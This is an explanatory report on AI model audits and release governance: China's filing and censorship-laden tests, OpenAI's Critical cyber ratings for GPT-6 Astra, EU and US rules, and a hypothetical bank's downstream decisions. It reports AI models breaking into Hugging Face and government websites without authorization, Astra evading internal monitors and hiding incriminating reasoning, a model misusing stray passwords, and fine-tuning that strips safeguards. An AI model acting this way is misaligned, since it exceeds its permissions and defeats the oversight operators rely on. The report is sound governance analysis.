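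Regulators have read it broadly, however. The pseudonymous Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* and concluded that the duty generally covers all public-facing chatbots and image generators, including those that customers reach through an API. It may also cover some products meant only for businesses. Internal company tools, unreleased research and services offered only abroad fall outside the system, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape*. A developer's most capable model may therefore never go through the check if only its own engineers use it.

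Most providers complete two filings. The older one comes from rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for a feed. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) dates these rules to March 2022. The rules let a provider file up to ten working days after launch, and Bit Wise's sources called this filing largely a formality. The filing for generative AI is much harder because officials test the model themselves.

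### From the company's own assessment to a filing number

The Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes the procedure:

1. The company notifies the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service and writes a report.
3. It submits the report with its user agreement, privacy policy, rules for labeling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also provides test accounts.
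4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it isn't satisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and applies again.
5. The national CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical review. A service that passes gets a filing number, and one that fails has to go through the filing again.
6. The CAC adds the service to a public list.

Officials get two kinds of test account, one with the company's content moderation and one without it, so they can see whether the model itself avoids a forbidden answer or a filter catches it. Outside testers of American models have often had to negotiate for the access needed to make this distinction.

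Developers may have to fine-tune a model several times before the CAC is satisfied. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests to other organizations, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. There is no official account of what the testers ask. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices run tests or just forward the documents, and practice may differ by province.

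ChinaTalk puts the usual filing time at two to five months. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the city's average to two months by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

### The 31 risks

Companies now assess themselves against GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on November 1, 2025. It replaced TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is a full translation of the new standard. The organizations that drafted the standard included universities, state bodies and some of the companies that have to pass the assessment, such as Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company.

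The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Companies must compile at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 200 | 50 |
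| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | No minimum | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, breaches of privacy, harm to health | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | No minimum | 20 |

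The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can decide what the other 870 cover. The bank must include questions in every language the service supports. Tern's auditors could leave out smaller European languages and report the omission, but a provider that offered Tern in Estonian in China would need Estonian test questions. Companies have to update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly.

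### Sampling the training data and the answers

The checks start with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company samples the content and must reject the source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy." This mainly means content that contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The company samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. It must then filter all the data before training.

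An assessor checks the filtered data and the model's behavior with random samples:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions, read by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
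| Answers to test questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers appear in the standard's main requirements. The other figures come from an appendix of methods marked "for reference." But the standard's introduction says it supports filing, so a company that ignored those figures would take a risk. CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

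Each of the two refusal tests uses a bank of at least 500 questions. With 300 questions in each sample, the model must refuse at least 285 in the first test and no more than 15 in the second, so a model that refused everything would pass the first and fail the second. The second test covers ordinary questions about subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health. The model must therefore answer questions about Chinese politics, but its answers can still fail the content test if they contain a listed risk.

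### What 900 acceptable answers show

Suppose people read Tern's answers to 1,000 test questions and accept 900, exactly the pass mark. The margin of error is about 1.9 points, so Tern's true acceptance rate is probably between about 88% and 92%. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass about one time in six. If its developer could draw three fresh samples and submit the best, that chance would rise to about 42%. The officials' own tests make it harder to benefit from picking the best sample. A developer that wants to pass reliably could aim for a true rate of about 92%, which would give it about a 99% chance of passing.

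A model can get a high overall score while failing every question on some risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, each of the 14 risks in the last three groups may have only 20. If a model gave unacceptable answers to every question on nine of those risks and acceptable answers to all the others, it would fail only 180 questions, or 9%, and would probably pass. A provincial official could spot this from the separate results, but the standard sets no pass mark for individual risks.

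The company also writes the questions it uses in its own assessment. The standard suggests improving the model with a bank of questions that cause risky outputs, and doesn't require these to differ from the questions in the final test. A model could therefore pass because the company trained it on the test questions. Fresh questions from the officials would expose this, but outsiders can't tell how many they use.

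### Registering a product built on a filed model

A company that calls a filed model directly, for example through an API, can register its product with the CAC's local office instead of filing. In Guangzhou, the guide exempts the company from submitting a security assessment report, but not from submitting any of the other documents. A successful applicant gets a launch number. Products must display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number in a prominent place or on the product's information page.

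This way, one model's clearance can serve many later products, whose makers don't have to sample the training data again. The arrangement resembles the layered audits that Mökander and colleagues proposed, in which audits of the model support later audits of applications. But the clearance covers only the filed model as the CAC reviewed it, and a product can fail in other ways. A tutoring company might give the model bad standing instructions or connect it to an unreliable database. If the company trained the model further, it would presumably need its own filing, because it would no longer be calling the filed model directly.

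TC260-003 explicitly required anyone building on another company's foundation model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard does not state this requirement, but the lighter procedure is still open only to products that use filed models.

### Filing counts and the changes of 2026

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 products had completed registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The figures for earlier years come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026):

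| Date | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

There were 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, more of each than in all of 2025. Registrations outnumbered filings for the first time, as one would expect if more companies are building on existing models.

The totals don't show how hard the test is, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. A company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again, so it never clearly fails. The totals also don't count versions separately. ChinaTalk reports that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry, and that most updates don't appear in the registry. The standard requires companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but a customer can't tell from a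 product's filing number which checkpoint officials tested.

On July 15, 2026, the CAC approved the first seven services whose models run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026). By November 9, Apple's filing also covered its tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). A filter on the developer's servers can't check what a phone generates offline, so the standard requires a security module on the device that screens the output, keeps logs and updates its keywords when the phone is online.

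Separate rules for services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July, and the CAC's count for September and October includes one filing of this kind. The results of the first stage of a government campaign against misuse of AI also came out in July. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that regulators had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That is over six times the number of filings and registrations combined. The violations may not all have concerned filing, but the number suggests that the registry lists only a small part of what is on the market.

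### Registration or license

Researchers disagree about how strict the procedure is. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who saw that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices and did not need a license before launch. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that regulators turned registration into something like licensing by refusing to accept registrations until a model satisfied them.

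The evidence since then favors Sheehan. The Guangzhou guide has officials test the model before it gets a number, and Bit Wise found that regulators could keep a product offline if they disliked the results. Even Apple had to wait. In March 2026, a software fault briefly let some users in China switch on Apple Intelligence. Apple fixed it, and the service remained unavailable pending approval, according to Ma (2026), in *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence access in China*. (The approval came three and a half months later, but how much of the wait was due to testing is unknown.)

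China therefore has a mandatory check that hundreds of services complete each year, and it gives the government access to the model and the power to delay a launch. The British and American institutes depend on developers' cooperation for much the same access. The Chinese check gives the public little assurance, though, because a filing number shows that a service passed but not its scores or the questions.

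### A safety test that is also a censorship test

Political content is central to the test. Incitement to overthrow the socialist system is first on the list of 31 risks, and the second entry includes harming the national image. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the officials' tests to focus mainly on content control. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers that controlling information is the government's top priority, and notes that providers have lighter duties before launch for other risks. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, the draft of a companion standard on training data included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule in its definition of safety. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) warns that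 political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and run.

Much of the list, including discrimination, privacy and copyright, also concerns European regulators, and even the first group includes terrorism and pornography. A foreign company could reasonably be somewhat reassured by a model's separate results on those subjects, but not by the combined 90%, which also reflects political obedience. A truthful account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could count as an unacceptable answer, so a model could raise its score by becoming less honest on some subjects.

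### Catastrophic misuse

The 31 risks do not include loss of human control or help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A request for bomb-making instructions might fall under terrorism, but a model could pass by refusing, even if it were able to give them. The standard does not require a helpful-only version of the model, a simulated network or a comparison with human experts.

Under the 2024 document, providers were to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself (CSET, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). It also mentioned malware and biological and chemical weapons. But it included no test for any of these risks, and the 2025 standard dropped the passage.

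Chinese institutions have addressed these risks elsewhere, mostly in voluntary guidance. The standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and expanded a year later, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, published a framework for the most advanced models that proposes "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological threats. These lines are much closer to the thresholds that American developers use, but a company doesn't need to apply either framework to get a filing number.

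Binding rules may follow. In July 2026, the CAC published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services. Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026) describes a new section on AI that calls for a stronger response to the technology's larger safety risks. Merits & Tree reports that China's main planning agency said the same month that it would speed up work on an AI law. For now, developers decide whether to test for these dangers. Moonshot went beyond GB/T 45654 when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. If Tern's developer filed in China, it could reuse the auditors' tests for memorized personal data, but the standard would not require it to submit their findings on cyberattacks and weapons.

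## Using the findings to decide on release

In Europe and America, no official has to approve Tern before it goes on sale, so its developer decides what to do about the auditors' findings. The developer can release the model as planned, limit who can use its riskiest abilities, add safeguards, delay the launch or withhold it. A company that wants to launch can usually find a reason to once it has seen the results. The leading developers therefore decide in advance which protections each capability threshold will require.

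### Thresholds and safety margins

Suppose Tern's developer has decided that a model needs stronger protection against misuse if it can take over the auditors' test network in 30% of runs. Tern failed all ten of its runs, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%. The developer guesses that attackers' better tools a year after release could add 10 percentage points, so it requires the extra protection whenever this upper limit is above 20%. Tern therefore needs the protection even though it failed every run.

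The 10 points are a safety margin. If the developer thinks the result is too pessimistic, it can pay for more runs, and four more failures would lower the limit to about 19%. Those runs should have a bigger budget, because Tern was still making progress when the money ran out.

The EU Code requires signatories to use safety margins but doesn't set their size. The margins must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed some of what the model can do, and safeguards that somebody might get around.

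### What "Critical" means at OpenAI

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. A model reaches Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity, if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, because it found that the model couldn't carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

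To judge whether GPT-6 Astra fit this description, OpenAI's experts gave the model a goal and the target's source code, then supervised without offering ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra broke out of a browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses, and Astra adapted its attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user's account, it also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

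OpenAI applied the rating even though a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems and Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The UK institute's Zero Energy test later supported the rating. Interpreting the evidence generously was cautious because a higher rating requires more safeguards.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating and was already tightening its controls. OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3.

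### What OpenAI did before releasing GPT-6 Astra

A model rated Critical can still be released, but it requires safeguards during development as well as before launch. A model this good at hacking could do damage while only employees are using it. In July, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI took a week to discover it, according to Fortune (2026).

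OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after that incident and held back certain larger runs for longer. Once it suspected Astra might be Critical, it also paused any Astra work that did not meet its new security rules. It began monitoring all of Astra's internal tool use, with people on call who could stop a job, and required Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them.

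OpenAI released Astra to customers generally but restricted its use for security work. The default model refuses most requests to write a working demonstration of an attack, which defenders use to find out whether a flaw is dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4% of these tasks, compared with 92% for the version offered to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue. Even that version fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced hacking tasks. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

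OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that seems to exceed the user's instructions. The monitor runs while the model works, so harm can occur before the monitor reacts, and it can't pause some kinds of API request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to try.

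OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed an internal report on these safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside testers contributed evidence, but OpenAI set the threshold, judged whether the model had reached it, and decided how much protection was enough. The public received a summary of the internal report that left out details that might help attackers.

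### One model held back and another repaired

On September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned because the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that OpenAI's researchers were worried about unauthorized behavior. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, calls it a cancellation. Developers should say whether they are delaying or canceling a release, because a delay implies that they will fix and retest the same model.

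The decision shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a finished model without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that developers would do so under ordinary conditions, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorization, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. It also rated this model Critical in cybersecurity, and High for AI self-improvement. This was the first model it had released with a High self-improvement rating. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI with admitting the self-improvement rating but doubts that the added monitoring and alignment checks would be enough "if it mattered most."

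An outside evaluator's finding changed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| October 30 | SecureBio reports preliminary findings |
| November 6 | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| November 13 | SecureBio delivers its final report |
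| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model |

With OpenAI's biological filters off, the early version refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting past the checks on DNA orders, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. The updated version also refused all of them, as did every version with the filters on. The filters would have stopped these requests without the update, but the update restored a second layer of protection in case someone bypassed the filters.

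SecureBio needed no power to block the release, because OpenAI could fix the fault within days and had little reason to refuse. A finding that required months of retraining would be a harder test of the voluntary arrangement. The perfect score after the repair comes from the same benchmark that exposed the fault. If Tern's developer made a similar repair, the auditors should test the model on questions they had kept back, to check that it hadn't just learned to refuse one kind of prompt.

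### What Europe requires

Under the EU Code, a signatory may release a model only if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. It must explain this judgment to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report, which gives the reasons for proceeding, the safety margins, and the conditions under which the reasoning would no longer hold. The report also describes how the signatory reached its decision and whether outsiders had any input, and includes available reports from external evaluators.

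A signatory doesn't have to give the AI Office this report until the day the model goes on the market, so the Office doesn't get it in time to approve the release. The signatory can send an interim version that day and the full report up to 15 business days later.

Signatories must also have qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. They can skip external testing for a given risk if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through a full assessment. They can also skip it if they searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone suitable. In that case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

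A developer that releases several closely related models a year might often use the exception for similar models. Still, the duty is firmer than what companies promise in their own frameworks. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic and Google DeepMind as saying they use outside evaluations "as appropriate," and OpenAI as saying it uses them "when available and feasible."

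The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are binding, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since August 2, 2026. Developers don't need the Commission's permission to start selling a model, but the Commission can demand documents, test the model or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

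A model can fall under two sets of thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models subject to the EU Act, but its *Preparedness Framework* still applies to them and may define catastrophic risk differently. An auditor who reports that a model is "below the threshold" should name the framework that sets it.

### What American laws and pledges require

American developers face a mixture of state laws and voluntary federal arrangements:

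| Measure | What it asks of developers | Role of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and, by the day of release, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but don't have to use any |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No required audit |
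| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors | A third party audits compliance every year |
| Federal cyber tests, August 2026 | Developers may submit advanced models for tests of hacking ability before release | The government runs the tests |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Signatories form safety teams, set internal controls and have a board committee review compliance | Signatories hire an external auditor |

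None of these measures makes a release depend on an auditor's approval. New York came closest in June 2025, when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. Both states can fine developers that break their rules, up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

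The Illinois audit is mandatory, but it checks whether the company complies with the law, not whether a particular model is safe. It is also annual, which is too infrequent to guide most release decisions. Between September 3 and November 17, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and the GPT-6.2 models. An auditor might examine all three launches long after customers had started using the models.

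The federal cyber tests come earlier in the process. An executive order of June 2 called for them, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House completed the framework on time. But the government can only invite companies to take part, and the framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders couldn't tell what result would cause concern.

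The accord had no deadlines until December 3. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have now agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. They are also to announce a timeline for technical safety controls by then, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and release several models before its auditor reported anything.

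### Whether anyone outside should be able to block a release

Critics of voluntary audits argue that a developer can ignore an auditor who has no power to stop a release. Gyges makes this objection about METR. Publishing their findings gives auditors some influence, but only if the contract allows it and customers care about the result.

Defenders reply that binding approval would be slow. China's procedure takes an average of two months in Beijing, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A two-month review would have taken up most of that time and could also have delayed safety improvements. Defenders add that nobody can yet measure the most serious risks well enough to justify a legal ban, and METR's doubts about the methods in Anthropic's risk report support this claim.

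Measurement errors would lead a licensing system to delay some safe models and approve some dangerous ones. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and its tests catch 80% of the dangerous models but also flag 10% of the safe ones. It would block eight dangerous models and nine safe ones, and approve two dangerous ones. If each block meant a two-month delay for further tests, the safe models would be delayed by 18 months in total. That could be reasonable if the blocks prevented eight major cyberattacks, but not if they prevented only eight minor embarrassments. The two dangerous models it approved would also go on sale with official approval, which might make customers less careful.

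However, poor measurement doesn't justify releasing a model by default, because tests that can't show a model is dangerous can't show it is safe either. Under voluntary audits, the public bears most of the burden of this uncertainty. OpenAI took on some of it in August, when it paused work because it could not rule out the Critical level. A regulator could require developers to pause in the same situation.

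The case for letting regulators block a release is strongest where tests are good and the possible harm is severe. Cyberattacks now meet both conditions fairly well. After a result like the one on Zero Energy, a regulator could block release until independent testers had attacked the safeguards. The evidence doesn't yet support requiring a license that covers every risk, and China's filing system shows that a government can use such a license to control political speech.

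A temporary hold would also need a way for warnings to reach someone with the authority to act. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious or unresolved concerns to the developer's board or another oversight body, and to a government agency if that fails. In Europe, the AI Office could then restrict the model. None of the American measures in the table gives an agency that power.

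A contract could fill part of the gap without a new law. Tern's developer could agree that if the model ever completes the test network, the developer will not release it until the auditors have tested the finished safeguards. The contract could also allow the auditors to announce any breach. This would give them real influence over one well-defined danger, but a developer that expected a bad result would be the least likely to sign.

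## Passing the findings to those who build on the model

If Tern's developer releases the model, many people who need the audit will work at companies that had no part in it. A bank that wants to build a customer assistant has to decide which findings apply to its product. It usually can't question the auditors, and it will add instructions, documents and tools that they never saw.

### What a finding has to include

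A bank can't do much with the statement that Tern scored 80% on factual questions. It also needs to know which version the auditors tested and how, what the model got wrong, which uses nobody tested, and which changes would make the result void. For Tern, the entry on accuracy might read:

> The March 2 checkpoint correctly answered 80% of 500 factual questions in English (margin of error 3.5 points). It had no web search or reference documents. It did worst on tax rules and drug doses, and sounded just as certain when it was wrong. The auditors did not test other languages or questions about documents the user supplies. This finding no longer applies if the developer changes the weights or a customer trains the model further.

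Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically in this way until an auditor has reviewed the change. Information security certificates already work similarly, but AI developers may update their products far more often. The bank should therefore ask for a fixed version of Tern, if the developer offers one, and for advance notice of changes. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) point out in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* that people continuously retrain open-weight models and upload them again, which makes it hard to know which version to audit.

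The bank may also never see the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the developer's board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators, while outsiders get a standardized summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The bank might learn from such a summary that the auditors had tested accuracy, but not that Tern was bad at tax rules. Auditors should include known weaknesses in the public summary unless the details would help an attacker.

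### What EU law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to prepare separate documents for regulators and for downstream providers. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which reproduces the law as of July 27, 2026, the technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, but only the AI Office and national authorities can request it. Downstream providers get other documents, which must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

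The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of these documents, which largely match the entries for downstream providers on the EU's documentation form. The list doesn't include test results or known weaknesses, so a developer could supply every item and still leave the bank unaware that Tern invents tax rules. However, the list is only a minimum, so the bank can argue that it doesn't yet have the good understanding the law entitles it to.

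Developers that have signed the Code of Practice, as Tern's has, make a firmer commitment. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires them to publish contact details for such requests and provide additional information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. They must answer within 14 days, unless the circumstances are exceptional. They may still protect trade secrets and could more easily refuse a request for all their test results, so the bank should ask narrow questions, such as how often Tern was wrong about consumer credit and what test setup the auditors used.

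These duties don't apply to a model under a free and open-source license unless it carries systemic risk. A company that builds on a small open model may therefore have no right to this documentation, though it can run its own tests on the weights.

If a developer doesn't comply, a downstream provider can complain to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the complaint must give reasons and enough information to assess the alleged breach. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones, which may deter a company that depends on one developer. The AI Office has started using its powers, and sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests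 for information*.

### When a company takes on the developer's duties

A company that modifies a model can become its provider in the legal sense and take on some of the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the rule of thumb that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

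Few companies will come close to the threshold. Further training takes about as much computation per token as the original training, so the threshold for Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, is roughly 5.2 trillion tokens. A bank that trained the model once on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would use 10 million tokens, about 1/520,000 of the threshold.

If the company doesn't know how much computation went into the original model and can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original carried systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it didn't. A company that passes the threshold has to document only its modification and the new training data. But if the original carried systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the systemic risks of the new version.

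Below the threshold, the original developer seems to remain responsible, even though it didn't make the change. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, takes this view but makes an exception for companies that put the modified model on the market under their own name or trademark. A bank that wanted to sell its version of Tern to other banks should get legal advice first, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

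Computing power is a convenient test for regulators, but it doesn't reliably show how much a model's behavior has changed. A company can connect a model to powerful new tools without any training. Brundage and colleagues would count that company as a developer if the tools significantly extended what the model could do.

### Which findings carry over to a product

Memorized text stays in the weights, so if the auditors got Tern to repeat a private phone number, every product that uses the same weights could leak it. The bank can filter the number out of answers, but changing Tern's instructions won't delete it from the weights. If the bank trains Tern further on its customers' conversations, the model may memorize those too, and the auditors can't have tested for that. The bank could test for it by planting canaries in its data before training and measuring their exposure afterward.

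Evidence that Tern can do something is generally more likely to hold in a product built on it than evidence that it can't. If Tern broke into a test network during the audit, it probably still has that skill inside a banking app, but a task it failed may become easy once the bank gives it a search tool. Its accuracy can also rise or fall when it works from the bank's documents instead of from memory.

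Refusal rates are among the findings least likely to carry over to a product, because they depend on the whole setup. The bank might give Tern standing instructions to be as helpful as possible, or its contract might not include a filter that was on during the audit. If Tern can read emails, someone might hide instructions in one. So the bank should measure refusals in the assembled product.

Further training can weaken refusals even if nobody intends it to. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. They found that harmless training data also weakened safeguards, though to a lesser extent. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites this study and three later ones as evidence that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade a model's safety. A company can't prevent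 this by screening its data for toxic content, because harmless examples contain none.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety is also hard to predict. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found surprisingly large differences in safety scores after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning can make a model less safe or safer than the original, depending on the benchmark and on what scores the answers. Training for longer generally improved both safety and performance on the new task. SafeLoRA, a method designed to preserve safety during fine-tuning, gave very different results across models and datasets.

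A company that trains Tern further has to test the exact version it will release. Suppose it trains three copies on the same conversations with different random settings, and they refuse 282, 264 and 231 of 300 harmful requests. If it tests the first copy and releases the third, it will expect 6% of such requests to get through when the real figure is 23%. It should also use more than one benchmark and read some of the answers, since an automatic scorer might count garbled text as safe.

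### A bank reads five findings

Suppose an Estonian bank wants to use Tern, without further training, to answer customers' questions in English and Estonian. The assistant will be able to look up balances and block lost cards. The bank picks out five findings from the audit and decides what to do about each:

| Finding | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tern's training data end in September | Rely on it | The bank's instructions can't change this, so it will supply current interest rates itself |
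| Tern answered 80% of 500 factual questions in English correctly | Retest | Customers will ask about the bank's own fees, often in Estonian, and Tern will have the fee list |
| With the developer's filters on, Tern refused 95% of harmful requests | Retest | The bank's contract doesn't include all of those filters, and its instructions are different |
| The auditors extracted 14 private phone numbers | Add a control | The numbers are still in the weights, so the bank will block any phone number that isn't on an approved list |
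| Tern misused a stray password in 3% of scenarios that contained one | Add a control | Customers sometimes type their passwords into the chat |

To retest accuracy, the bank's staff grade Tern's answers to 200 real customer questions in each language. Tern gets 192 right in English (96%) and 180 in Estonian (90%). The margin of error on the 6-point difference is about 5 points, so Tern is probably worse in Estonian. With 5,000 Estonian questions a day, the bank could expect about 500 wrong answers. It might launch the assistant in English first and leave Estonian questions about fees to its staff.

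The bank checks the logs of its old chatbot and finds that customers typed in a password in about one conversation in 200. With 200,000 conversations a month and the auditors' 3% rate, Tern would misuse about 30 passwords a month. A filter that removes 95% of passwords before Tern sees them would reduce this to one or two. These figures are rough because the auditors' scenarios involved repairing code, and Tern may behave differently in a chat about a lost card. The bank should also make sure the assistant can't log in to anything with a customer's password.

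The audit can't cover everything that might go wrong at the bank. Mökander and colleagues note that when a model correctly infers sensitive information about users, some of the risks can be audited only in the application. Tern might infer from someone's payments that they are pregnant or seriously ill, and mention it. The bank would have to test for this with invented customers before launch. Mökander and colleagues also suggest monitoring programs that check a product's outputs after release and raise an alert or intervene when those outputs fall outside set limits.

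### Whether anyone uses the documentation

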